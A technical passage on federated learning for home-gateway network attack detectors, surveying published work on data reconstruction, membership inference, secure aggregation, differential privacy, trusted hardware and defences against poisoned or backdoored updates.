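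Each neuron in the first layer can yield at most one record, so this attack can recover no more than 32 records per round from a gateway model with 32 neurons in that layer. The attack also tends to recover unusual records first, because they activate neurons that the others do not. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi observed this with images. If it holds for traffic, the records most at risk are those of unusual events, such as a visitor's phone joining the network one night.

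The experiment favours the attacker in that each participant takes a single training step per round, and the watching server sees a model with fresh random weights. In federated averaging, participants take many steps, so they process the last batch with different weights from those the server sent out. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found reconstruction significantly harder under these conditions. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging to future work.

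Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, tested this with a dishonest server and tabular records. With such records, the attacker cannot tell a correct reconstruction from a blend of several, because a blended row of numbers, unlike a blended photograph, looks like any other. Their attack therefore includes an algebraic test for whether the server has isolated a single record. When a participant took one step per round on 2,048 census records, the server recovered all of them within 11 rounds, with no false ones.

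The attack was weaker but still worked when the participant took several training steps per round. The researchers gave a participant 1,024 records and ran the attack for 30 rounds. The server recovered 84% of the records in the best case, with four steps per round, and 25% in the worst, with 40 steps, where about one reconstruction in ten was false. The steps were very small, which keeps the weights close to those the server sent and probably helps the attacker. The experiment tested at most five passes over the data per round, while DÏoT's gateways made 17.

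The server in this attack has to give all the neurons in the first layer the same weights, which a gateway could easily notice if it inspected each new model before training on it. Diana and colleagues assume that participants accept whatever the server sends, as participants in most systems do today.

### How much of this applies to an attack detector

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that the threat is narrower than early demonstrations suggested. They attacked modern image classifiers and object detectors as an honest but curious server would, searching for images that reproduce the update. All three object detectors resisted when participants trained them in the normal way. One became vulnerable only when participants trained in a mode intended for using a finished model. The researchers conclude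 that reconstructing images this way is improbable in modern, well-tuned systems, even with one image per batch. (Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, a company that sells federated learning software.)

Their result offers little reassurance about attack detectors. They excluded dishonest servers and attacks that use the exact division described above, and they left open whether the conclusion extends beyond images. Attack detectors are typically small networks that take a few dozen numbers as input, often through a fully connected first layer, and the exact attacks work best under these conditions.

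Having few measurements per record does help against one family of attacks. *SPEAR++* (2025), an attack of this kind, handles batches ten times larger than its predecessor could, with a server that only observes. Its developers report that it still works under added noise and federated averaging. But according to Diana and colleagues, it needs a batch smaller than the number of measurements per record, so it would not work on batches of 31 or more from the Raspberry Pi detector, which uses 31 measurements.

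Recurrent models such as DÏoT's, by contrast, pass all 20 symbols of a sequence through the same weights, so even an update from one sequence mixes the symbols' contributions. But if the model has separate input weights for each symbol, the weights for symbols that never occurred may not change, and the update would then reveal which kinds of packet the household's devices sent.

Attacks have also spread to large batches, leaks that accumulate over several rounds, and language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). No single experiment covers all of these. It is sensible to assume that a dishonest server can recover some of a gateway's records, and that an honest but curious one can do so if participants take few training steps on small batches.

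### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is a more modest attack. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Models usually make smaller errors on data they have trained on.

Suppose someone has a recording of a particular phone's traffic and wants to know whether that phone was in a particular home. The shared model rebuilds the recording with an error of 0.09. After an update from that home's gateway, the error is 0.01. The drop suggests that the gateway trained on the phone's traffic. An attacker who sees only the finished shared model can run a similar test, but will learn only that some participant had the phone's traffic, not which one.

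AEPD and EDPS consider the gateway's own model the more revealing of the two in the early rounds, when it has just begun training on local data. The finished model also carries some risk, since every participant receives it, including any malicious ones. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* therefore distinguishes input privacy, which protects the updates during training, from output privacy, which protects the training data from anyone who has the finished model. A measure that provides one may not provide the other.

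### What regulators expect

Data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so it matters legally whether model updates are anonymous. In their June 2025 briefing, the AEPD and EDPS say that updates cannot be assumed to be anonymous, but they do not declare them to be personal data either. They expect that reconstructing data from updates will often be impossible and will otherwise recover only a fraction of the data. They say that whoever is responsible for the processing must still examine the particular system at the outset and add safeguards if personal data could be extracted. They also want the people concerned to be told of the risk. The briefing describes the technology and does not represent the EDPS's official policy.

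The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similar view in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post for the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. It asks organisations to consider what an attacker could learn by observing gradients, single updates or changes in the model over time, or by manipulating the model. It recommends a "motivated intruder" test of whether a determined person could identify someone from the information available. Where the assessment finds a risk, the regulator expects organisations to combine federated learning with other protections. NIST, which sets standards but does not enforce privacy law, also considers federated learning incomplete on its own.

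Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model used tabular data, as most attack detectors do. After the privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, the providers did not extend the project. The Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to such projects, provided that organisations assess the risks properly.

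An operator of home gateways would struggle to argue that its model updates are anonymous, because it knows which customer each gateway belongs to and the traffic behind an update may include network addresses. Removing customers' names would leave the rest of each update unchanged.

### Adding up updates without seeing them

Federated averaging needs only the total of the updates, so secure aggregation can hide the individual updates from the server. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of secure aggregation in federated learning to Bonawitz and colleagues, who had each pair of participants agree on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

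For example, three gateways, A, B and C, have the values 4, 7 and 1 for one parameter. A and B agree on the number 5, B and C on 3, and C and A on 2.

| Gateway | Value | Masks | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 5 − 2 | 7 |
| B | 7 | − 5 + 3 | 5 |
| C | 1 | − 3 + 2 | 0 |
| Total | **12** | 0 | **12** |

The server receives 7, 5 and 0. None of these matches the sending gateway's original value, but each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the total is still 12. Real protocols draw masks from a huge range and let the numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the original. For a model with many parameters, each pair of gateways shares one short secret and generates all its masks from it.

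The weighted average works the same way, except that each gateway multiplies its value by its sample count before masking. With the figures from the first worked example, the three gateways would mask 20, 120 and 300. The server would get a total of 440 and divide it by the 1,000 samples, which gives 0.44, as before.

If a participant drops out, the masks it shared with the others no longer cancel. Suppose B disappears after agreeing on its masks. The server receives 7 and 0, which add up to 7, although the true values of A and C add up to 5. The error of 2 comes from the masks A and C shared with B. Del Pozzo and colleagues describe how the original protocol handles this with secret sharing. Each participant splits the secrets behind its masks into pieces and distributes them, so that enough participants together can rebuild the secrets.

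For example, to share the number 6, a participant can choose a line that starts at 6 and rises by 2 at every step, then hand out its later heights, 8, 10 and 12. Any two of these heights determine the line and its starting point, but one alone fits a line from any starting point. If B drops out, the server can collect enough pieces from the others to work out B's leftover masks and remove them.

This creates a new risk, because B may only have been slow. If the server removes B's masks and B's masked update then arrives, the server can read it. Each participant therefore also adds a private mask and distributes pieces of that secret too. For each participant, the others will help the server remove either the pairwise masks (if the participant dropped out) or the private mask (if it stayed), but never both.

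The protection depends on who cooperates with the server. If A and C both collude with it, they know the masks B used, 5 and 3, and can turn B's masked value of 5 back into 7. They can also find the 7 without the masks by subtracting their own values, 4 and 1, from the total of 12. No protocol can prevent this when everyone else colludes. A dishonest server might also invent participants, which is harder to notice among thousands of home gateways than among ten companies. Having someone other than the server certify each gateway's identity would make inventing participants more difficult.

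NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* notes that Google has deployed secure aggregation, and describes two alternatives, homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. Either the participants must then share the key among themselves, or a party other than the server must hold it, decrypt only totals and not collude with the server.

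The design from Del Pozzo and colleagues spreads the work over several servers and keeps working even if some of them stop or misbehave. Gateways never communicate with one another. The system favours gateways whose updates were missing from earlier rounds, because always taking the fastest would expose those gateways most often. In every version, the server can no longer compare individual updates, which many participant checks rely on.

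### What the total still reveals

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update, but the server still sees the exact total. If A, B and C take part in one round and only A and C in the next, and the totals are 12 and 5, the server can guess that B's value was about 7. The guess is rough because the values change between rounds, but it improves as training converges.

Reconstruction attacks can also work on the total of the gateways' updates. When every gateway takes a single step per round, the total is the update that one participant with all the records would have sent. A server attacking the total from twenty gateways with 100 records each therefore faces much the same problem as Diana and colleagues, who recovered 2,048 census records. The server would not know which household each record came from unless the record contained a clue such as an address. A server that only watches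 would fare much worse, since the method of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 2% of the motion records from a batch of 1,024.

A dishonest server can also isolate one participant's update. It could send every other participant a model whose neurons never activate, so that their updates are zero and the total is that one participant's update. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attacks that suppress gradients during aggregation and suggests cryptographic consistency checks as a partial defence. Gateways could also compare short fingerprints of the models they received before training them.

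Secure aggregation does not reliably prevent membership inference either. *Secure aggregation is not private against membership inference attacks*, a 2024 paper by Ngo, Östman and colleagues, describes a test in which the server is given two candidate updates and must determine, from the total of a single round, which one a participant sent. The server often could. The other participants' updates act as noise that should hide the difference, but an update consists of thousands of numbers, each of which gives a faint clue, and together the clues are strong. The test favors the attacker, who has to know both candidates beforehand, but it contradicts the idea that adding an update to many others is enough to hide it. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) treat the finding as the reason to combine secure aggregation with differential privacy.

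### Limiting what anyone can learn

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a system releases. Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a random procedure that turns a dataset into a result, such as a trained model. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

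If ε is 0.1, a result that has a 10% chance without your data has at most about an 11% chance with it, so anyone who sees the result learns very little about whether you took part. With ε at 1, the limit is 27%. With ε at 5, the formula allows a factor of 148, which is a weak guarantee. The limit holds however clever the attacker is and whatever else they know.

What the guarantee protects depends on how "one person's data" is defined. If the two datasets differ in a single window of traffic, the guarantee protects that window, but an attacker may still learn a household's habits from thousands of windows. Protecting the whole household means letting the datasets differ in everything one gateway contributes, which requires more noise.

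Federated systems usually achieve this by clipping updates and adding noise. Clipping shortens any update whose length exceeds a set limit. If the limit is 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The system then adds random noise in proportion to the limit. Without clipping, a participant could move the average by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide that effect.

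Where the noise is added matters a good deal. The table compares standard deviations for a single parameter under three arrangements with roughly the same formal guarantee, assuming 100 equally weighted gateways and a clipping limit of 1.

| Who adds the noise | Noise on each update | Noise on the average | Whom participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gateway, enough to protect itself alone | 1 | 0.1 | nobody else |
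| The server, after adding up the updates | 0 | 0.01 | the server |
| Each gateway, a small share, with secure aggregation | 0.1 | 0.01 | enough other gateways to add their share |

When 100 gateways each add independent noise to their updates, the noise partly cancels, so the average is only a tenth as noisy as each update. If the server adds the noise instead, it does so only once, and the average has ten times less noise than when the gateways add it. Combining gateway noise with secure aggregation achieves the same without giving the server any individual updates. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes this method and notes that it protects the finished model even if the server is malicious, provided each participant adds its noise correctly. A gateway that leaves out its share weakens everybody's protection.

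The noise of 0.01 applies to every parameter, so its total length grows with the size of the model. The digit-reading network from the first section has 199,210 parameters, and the noise on all of them together has a typical length of 4.5, compared with 1 for the update. For a detector with 2,000 parameters, it is 0.45. This is why NIST warns that larger neural networks are harder to train with differential privacy, and it is a good reason to keep an attack detector small. Adding participants also helps, since the noise on the average is ten times smaller with 1,000 gateways than with 100. NIST adds that training first on public data, without noise, and using private data only for the final adjustment can recover much of the lost accuracy.

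Privacy also wears out with repetition. Del Pozzo and colleagues give the cost of T rounds with noise σ, measured relative to the clipping limit, as

ε(α) = αT / 2σ²

Rényi differential privacy is a variant of differential privacy that makes the privacy loss from successive rounds easy to add up. Ten times as many rounds need about 3.2 times as much noise for the same total loss. In ordinary differential privacy, allowing a 1 in 100,000 chance that the guarantee fails, noise equal to the clipping limit gives a privacy loss ε of about 5 for one round and about 31 for twenty. Choosing a random subset of participants in each round lowers the loss, as long as nobody knows who took part. If a detector retrains indefinitely, the operator has to set a limit on total loss and stop or change the data when it is reached.

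Chen and colleagues found that adding noise to the updates reduced accuracy on KDD99 from 99.6% to 98.5%, nearly quadrupling the errors. Traffic generated from what the attacker recovered still sometimes got past detectors. Their own alternative, which trains on invented records that produce almost the same gradients as the real ones, let the attacker recover less but reduced accuracy by up to 3 percentage points at its best settings. They analyse its privacy mathematically, but it does not give the guarantee of differential privacy, which holds even against unknown attacks.

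Noise that protects whole households makes it hard for an attack detector to learn about attacks that only one participant has seen. Such noise guarantees that the shared model comes out almost the same with or without any one participant. In the comparison by Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues, only one participant had suffered web floods, so a model that strictly hid that participant's contribution could not learn much about web floods from it.

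### Trusted hardware

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so even the computer's owner cannot read it. Gateways send encrypted updates to an enclave on the server, which decrypts and averages them and releases only the new model. Before sending anything, a gateway can request a signed statement from the processor identifying the program running in the enclave.

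This avoids most of the masks and extra messages, and the program inside can still examine individual updates. But participants have to trust the processor's manufacturer and the correctness of its design, as NIST points out. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attack named TEE.fail could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the server's operator has.

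Google announced in March 2025 that its Gboard keyboard was using enclaves to discover new words. Phones upload encrypted data, not just model updates. Only approved software inside an enclave should be able to decrypt the data, so Google is not supposed to be able to read them. An operator who used this design for gateways could no longer tell customers that their data never leave the house. An enclave also does not prevent membership inference against the model it releases, so the software inside has to add noise as well.

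### What each measure hides

| Measure | What it hides | From whom | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | raw traffic, but not what updates reveal about it | the server and other participants | small in DÏoT's test (detection fell from 95.6% to 94.1% with 15 gateways), larger with uneven data |
| Secure aggregation with masks | individual updates, but not their total | the server, unless too many participants collude with it | practically none |
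| Homomorphic encryption | individual updates, but not their total | the server, if the key holder does not collude with it | practically none |
| Noise added by each gateway for itself | each record's or household's contribution, up to ε | everyone, including the server | highest: with 100 gateways, about ten times the noise of the next two rows |
| Small noise from each gateway, with secure aggregation | the contribution to the total and to the finished model, up to ε | everyone, if enough gateways add their share | moderate, and lower with more gateways or a smaller model |
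| Noise added by the server | the contribution to the finished model, up to ε | everyone except the server | about the same as the previous row |
| Secure enclave on the server | individual updates and their total, but not the released model | the server's operator, if the hardware holds | none, unless the program also adds noise |

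## Working out how participants could poison the detector

Secure aggregation protects participants from the server, but it doesn't protect the shared model from malicious participants, because the server adds a poisoned update to the total without seeing it. Before choosing defences, an operator has to work out who might send such an update and how. This description of the attackers a system must withstand is called a threat model.

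### Writing a threat model

A threat model for poisoning should specify what the attacker controls, knows and wants, what share of the participants they hold, and how long the attack can last. Duration is one of four criteria that Busnel and Lavaur take from a 2023 survey by Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues. An attacker who can poison every round may change the model a little at a time.

| What the attacker controls | What they can change | What it takes |
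|---|---|---|
| A device behind a gateway | the traffic the gateway learns from | a vulnerable device, or one the attacker buys and connects |
| A gateway | the data, the labels, the update and the declared sample count | owning the gateway, or a flaw in its software |
| Many fake participants | the same as for a gateway, many times over | an enrolment process that does not check for real gateways |
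| An organisation's labelling process | the labels on its traffic | an insider, or tampering by a supplier |

What attackers know depends partly on the system. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, assumed that someone who can only tamper with data knows nothing about the shared model. They had phones in mind, where the model in training differs from the one in use and an attacker must break into a phone to read it. That assumption doesn't suit an attack detector, because every gateway receives and runs the shared model. Anyone can buy a gateway and try to extract the model, so an operator should assume that the attacker has a copy.

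An attacker may want to make the detector useless in general, or to give it a single blind spot while it otherwise works well. A blind spot is harder to notice, but a general decline can also go unseen if it is small. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that clean training would have reached 85%.

The share should be based only on the participants who train the model in question. This matters a lot when each device type has its own model, as in DÏoT.

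A company that runs home gateways might complete its threat model as follows. An outside attacker has malware in a fifth of the homes that own one type of camera. The malware can send any traffic but cannot change the gateway's software. The attacker also owns a gateway and has read every version of the detector. They want the detector to treat the camera's scanning traffic as normal, and they can keep trying through every retraining.

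Given this description, verifying the gateways' software would not help, because nobody has altered it. The participant check also has to work when a fifth of the participants are malicious, and a new model needs to be tested on scanning traffic from that camera before release.

Choosing which attackers to plan for is the difficult part. NIST's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* warns that it is often very hard to be sure which attackers are realistic, and that a wrong choice can leave a system poorly defended. Two University of Liverpool researchers interviewed in it say the field still lacks a formal way to describe different assumptions, which makes defences hard to compare. It is safer to write several threat models and test against each.

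### Infected devices that teach the gateway

Nguyen and colleagues tested an attacker much like this one in 2020, on a system built like DÏoT. The attacker controls devices behind fewer than half of the gateways and knows how the whole system works, but cannot tamper with the gateways or the server. Each infected device slips some Mirai traffic into the data an honest gateway learns from.

The attacker has to keep the amount of malicious traffic low enough that it doesn't set off the gateway's alarm, which would keep the traffic out of training, or make the gateway's update stand out at the server. The researchers measured the dose as the ratio of malicious to harmless traffic.

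To find the gateway's limit, the researchers took 7,688 windows of traffic from five types of device and added malicious packets until the detector reacted, which happened at an average dose of 36.7%. DÏoT tolerates this much by design, because the majority rule that lets it ignore harmless noise also makes it ignore a minority of malicious packets.

The harmless traffic came from 46 consumer devices, 18 in a smart home and 28 in an office. The malicious traffic came from five devices infected with Mirai and covered 13 kinds of activity, such as scanning and flooding. The researchers sorted the devices into 24 types, trained a model for each, and gave each simulated gateway about 3,000 packets.

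The backdoor's success rate was the share of malicious samples that the poisoned model accepted as normal. In a test with 100 gateways and traffic from a Netatmo device, a dose of 35% at a fifth of the gateways was enough to make the model accept every malicious sample while still classifying all the harmless traffic correctly. The attack did not fully succeed when 5% or fewer of the gateways had an infected device.

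The researchers then added two defences, with infected devices behind 25 of 100 gateways. One sorted the updates into two clusters by their distances from one another and discarded the smaller cluster. The other clipped the updates and added noise to their average, as in differential privacy.

| Defence | Dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 20% | missed the poisoned updates; the backdoor succeeded completely after three rounds |
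| Clustering | 30% | found and removed the poisoned updates |
| Clipping and noise | 20% or more | the backdoor succeeded completely after four rounds, even with the strongest noise |

At a dose of 20%, each affected gateway trained on about 600 malicious packets. All 25 together contributed about 15,000, equal to 5% of the 300,000 or so harmless packets across the federation. A participant check would have had to detect the effect of this small addition. The poisoned updates were about as far from the honest ones as many honest updates were from each other, so the clustering could not easily separate them by distance.

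Clipping failed for a related reason. The researchers had based the limit on the length of honest updates, so a poisoned update of ordinary length passes unchanged. Noise did not remove the backdoor either, because it pushes each parameter in a random direction, while a quarter of the gateways push them the same way every round.

The strongest noise also cut accuracy on harmless traffic to 94.2%. The effect on false alarms depends on whether that figure counts windows or packets. If it counts windows, a home with 9,150 windows a week would get about 76 false alarms a day. If it counts packets, as the paper's wording suggests, DÏoT's majority rule would probably keep most of the errors from causing false alarms. The defence did not stop the backdoor.

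The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how likely the attack is. A quarter of all gateways is a large share, and all the malicious traffic came from one malware family. The experiment also used generic clustering in place of several published checks, which might have done better individually.

### Defences since 2020

Nguyen and colleagues proposed working on better checks at the server, on filtering or tolerating poisoned data at the gateway, and on detectors sensitive enough to detect small injections. Much of the later work has been on server checks. Busnel and Lavaur describe two of them. FLAME, which several members of Nguyen's team later built, compares participants' models with one another. In RADAR, participants test each other's models on their own data, and the server keeps a reputation for each participant.

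In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) had the server use a random selection of the model's features so that an attacker could not rely on any particular one. This sharply reduced the success of an attack that alters measurements.

FLAME, RADAR and the random selection all act on models or updates, so none of them stops a gateway from treating an infected device's traffic as normal, and the infected homes go on producing poisoned updates. A gateway could hold new traffic back for a few weeks and discard it if the device turns out to be infected. This would be easy to add, but it would not help against malware that stays quiet for longer than the delay.

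### Flipped labels

The 2020 attack suits a detector that learns from normal traffic alone. The simplest way to poison a classifier is label flipping, in which a participant marks attacks as harmless (or the reverse) and then trains normally. According to *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence against label flipping, the updates this produces can be of ordinary size, so clipping may not affect them.

Published results on label flipping seem to contradict one another. In *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) studied it systematically for collaborative intrusion detection and found that its effects ranged from severe to greatly reduced, depending on the training settings and the dataset's characteristics. The earlier conference version, *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2024), found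 that targeted attacks, which flip the labels of particular classes of traffic, did the most damage. The researchers also conclude that label flipping is hard to defend against when participants' data are uneven.

Smaller studies fall at both ends of this range. Nowroozi and colleagues tested one malicious participant in ten on two public collections of network traffic and found that label flipping had no significant effect on the shared model. They started by flipping 1% of the labels. If that means 1% of one participant's labels, only 0.1% of all labels were wrong, and a significant effect would have been surprising. *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* (Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues, 2025) reports a 10.53% fall in accuracy, mostly in the classes the attackers targeted, with very few malicious participants. *Adapt-LFA* introduces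 an attack that chooses which labels to flip by their effect on the model, to cause as many errors as possible.

Uneven data help to explain the gap. Suppose ten participants have equal amounts of data and all have suffered SYN floods. If one labels its floods as harmless, the other nine contradict it. Now suppose only two have suffered web floods, as could easily happen in a real federation. If one of them flips its labels, half of what the model learns about web floods is wrong. If the malicious participant is the only one that has seen web floods, nobody contradicts it. In every case the attacker is only one of the ten participants, and overall accuracy may hardly change, because web floods are rare.

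An attacker can also alter the measurements and leave the labels unchanged. Nowroozi and colleagues altered the measurements that mattered most to the classifier, and the attack often succeeded while overall accuracy stayed high. They assumed complete knowledge of the model and the training data, which is generous to the attacker, but the result is another reason to test a detector on each kind of attack separately.

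### Altered updates and fake participants

An attacker who controls the gateway's software can skip training and write the update directly, which is called model poisoning. Data poisoning is weaker because the attacker can only send updates that some set of data would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update directly can send a value of a million.

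Many model poisoning attacks assume that the malicious participants work together or that the attacker can read honest participants' updates. *XFED* (2026) assumes neither. Each hijacked device makes its own malicious update from what is on the device and never contacts the others. This kind of attack is harder to coordinate, but a defender has no traffic between the attackers to intercept, and the malicious updates need not resemble one another.

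An attacker can gain a large share of a federation without hijacking anyone by creating fake participants, which is known as a Sybil attack. If a federation has 1,000 gateways, an attacker who enrols 250 more controls 20% of it. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so 250 devices at that price would cost a little over $6,000. If the server accepts any program that follows the protocol, the attacker does not need the devices.

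Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Shejwalkar and colleagues set it aside because they think a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its account checks before deploying federated learning. *XFED* also treats fake participants as a less realistic way to gain a significant share of participants than quiet malware on real devices. A company that supplies its own gateways is well placed to prevent the attack, because it can give each gateway a certificate and link it to a customer. But the server must then identify each participant, which gives up the anonymity that McMahan and colleagues counted as a privacy advantage.

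### The dispute over realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that most research on poisoning greatly exaggerates the danger. Published attacks often assume that a quarter of participants are malicious. On Gboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% of participants a practical upper limit for attacks that poison data, and 0.01% for attacks that alter updates.

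Part of their argument is that an attacker would have to buy and modify phones, rent a large botnet or hide malicious code in a popular app, then avoid detection and keep up with a training system that changes often. Anyone capable of this, they say, could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware, and an insider with access to a tenth of all installations could probably control the server as well.

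They also tested poisoning on three standard tasks with thousands of participants. The server chose 25 to 50 of them per round. The table shows the accuracy with plain averaging and no defence.

| Task | No attack | 0.1% of participants poison data | 0.01% alter updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

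The researchers call this highly robust. Poisoned data did little harm, but losing nine or ten points when one participant in 10,000 is malicious is not reassuring. Elsewhere, the paper puts the loss on handwritten characters at about two points. The losses were not larger because the server selects participants at random. If it picks 50 per round and 0.01% are malicious, a malicious one takes part in about one round in 200.

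With plain averaging, though, that one round can ruin the model. The researchers measured damage by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that did well in round 400 and collapsed in round 401 would count as almost undamaged. An operator could go back to the model from the best round only by testing it every round and keeping earlier versions.

Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. When the server limited the length of each update, all the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of participants malicious. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants malicious, accuracy fell by less than five points. Limiting how much data each participant may contribute was also effective against poisoned data.

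However, the study covers only attacks meant to reduce accuracy in general, not backdoors, which are the more serious danger for an attack detector. Clipping did not stop the backdoor in the 2020 experiment, but that experiment assumed that 25% of participants were malicious, so the two results are compatible. Neither shows whether a simple defence would stop a backdoor when the attacker controls 1% of participants.

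Some later researchers designed attacks for realistic conditions. *BadSampler* (2024) uses the practical ranges set by earlier work in its experiments. Its attack uses only correctly labelled data and does damage by choosing which samples to train on, so a search for wrong labels would not detect it. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) takes 0.01% to 10% as the practical range for a backdoor attacker. The upper end is 1,000 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for altered updates.

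The most recent large comparison partly supports the sceptics. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind FedDef, re-ran about 15 published attacks on images, text and tables. Between 1% and 10% of participants were malicious, selection was random, and participants differed in data, computing power and connections. Several attacks that looked strong under ideal conditions lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's normal work. Success also varied more between datasets and from round to round, so they recommend reporting the average over the last tenth of the rounds instead of only the final round.

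They underestimate the chance of an attack lasting five rounds when several participants are malicious. Their figure of 0.001%, for a server that picks a tenth of participants each round, is the chance that one particular participant is picked five times in a row. If ten of 100 participants are malicious, the chance that at least one is picked is 67% in any round and about 13% in each of five consecutive rounds.

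They also list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that operators can install. Only three come with a robust aggregation rule, and most rely on plain averaging. The simple defences that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend may well be enough against general sabotage, but an operator cannot assume that they are switched on.

### Home gateways, factory routers and small consortia

Whether an attacker's share is tiny depends on how many participants train the same model. The figures below are illustrative.

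| Federation | Participants in one model | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home gateways, one model for all devices | 100,000 | 100 infected homes | 0.1% |
| Home gateways, one model per device type | 500 owners of one camera | the same 100 homes | 20% |
| One company's factory routers | 30 | 1 | 3.3% |
| Small consortium | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Home gateways that train a single model resemble the large systems that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe. If they train a model for each device type, the same infection can reach the share of participants that Nguyen and colleagues needed. Infected homes are likely to cluster by device type, because malware spreads through a flaw in a particular product. The argument from cost is also weaker here, because the attacker needs infected cameras and plugs, which are much easier to take over than phones, and botnets of them already exist. Gateways also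 stay online, so the server can include all of them in every round, and if it does, random selection gives no protection.

Home gateways are less likely to send altered updates if the operator maintains their software and verifies it remotely. But all the gateways probably run the same software, so a single flaw could expose many of them at once.

Factory routers have the same weakness, and one compromised router out of 30 is a larger fraction than any that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. But factory routers have the advantage of a single owner, who can inspect the traffic behind a suspicious update without asking anyone's permission. The operator of home gateways has promised its customers not to inspect their traffic.

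For consortia of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that members are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software, so an attacker would have to break into a company and stay there, or a member would have to risk prosecution. They also found that poisoned data had no effect, even with plain averaging, when it came from some of the many users whose data each organisation collects.

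This is reasonable for banks that train a credit model together. It is less convincing for intrusion detection, where companies join a consortium because they expect intruders in their networks. An intruder who has been in one member's network for months can influence the traffic that member records, and perhaps the labels, without any member breaking a contract.

*BRFID* (2026) tests this situation with three participants, one of which flips its labels. The researchers attribute the flipping to an insider or a compromised supplier. Each participant contributes 100 decision trees, small models that classify traffic through a series of yes-or-no questions. The shared detector takes a majority vote of all 300 trees, so the 200 honest trees can outvote the 100 corrupted ones.

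If all the corrupted trees vote "harmless", an alarm needs more than 150 votes from the 200 honest trees, so over three quarters of them must recognise the attack, compared with just over half if there were no malicious participant. The experiment gave every participant enough examples to learn what attacks look like. In a real consortium, perhaps only one honest member has seen a given attack, and its 100 trees could not outvote the other 200 even if all 100 were right.

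## Finding malicious participants when the server can read every update

A majority vote among decision trees limits the harm a corrupted participant can do but doesn't identify that participant. Robust aggregation does the same for federated averaging by combining the updates with a rule that limits the influence of a minority of extreme values. A participant check also identifies suspected participants. Every method in this section requires the server to read each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

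### Limiting harm or naming culprits

Robust aggregation suits a federation whose participants come and go, because an operator could do little about a one-time participant even after learning that it was malicious. The method does not label anyone as malicious, so its mistakes reduce accuracy somewhat but never result in an undeserved warning to a household.

Identifying a malicious participant is worth the effort when the operator can act on the result. A company can replace a hijacked factory router, and a gateway operator can tell a household that its camera is infected. Until someone acts, the same device will poison every later round. A federation whose participants stay from round to round can use a robust rule to protect the current round and a participant check to decide whom to investigate.

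### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. For the median, the server sorts the values that the participants sent and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it drops a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. If xᵢ is the value from participant i, and there are n participants,

median: g = med(x₁, …, xₙ)

trimmed mean: g = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)n)

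Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate these rules are when all participants hold equal amounts of data from the same source and fewer than half are malicious. For the trimmed mean, the operator must set β at least as high as the malicious share α, and so has to guess that share in advance. The remaining error is then of the order of

α/√s + 1/√(s·n)

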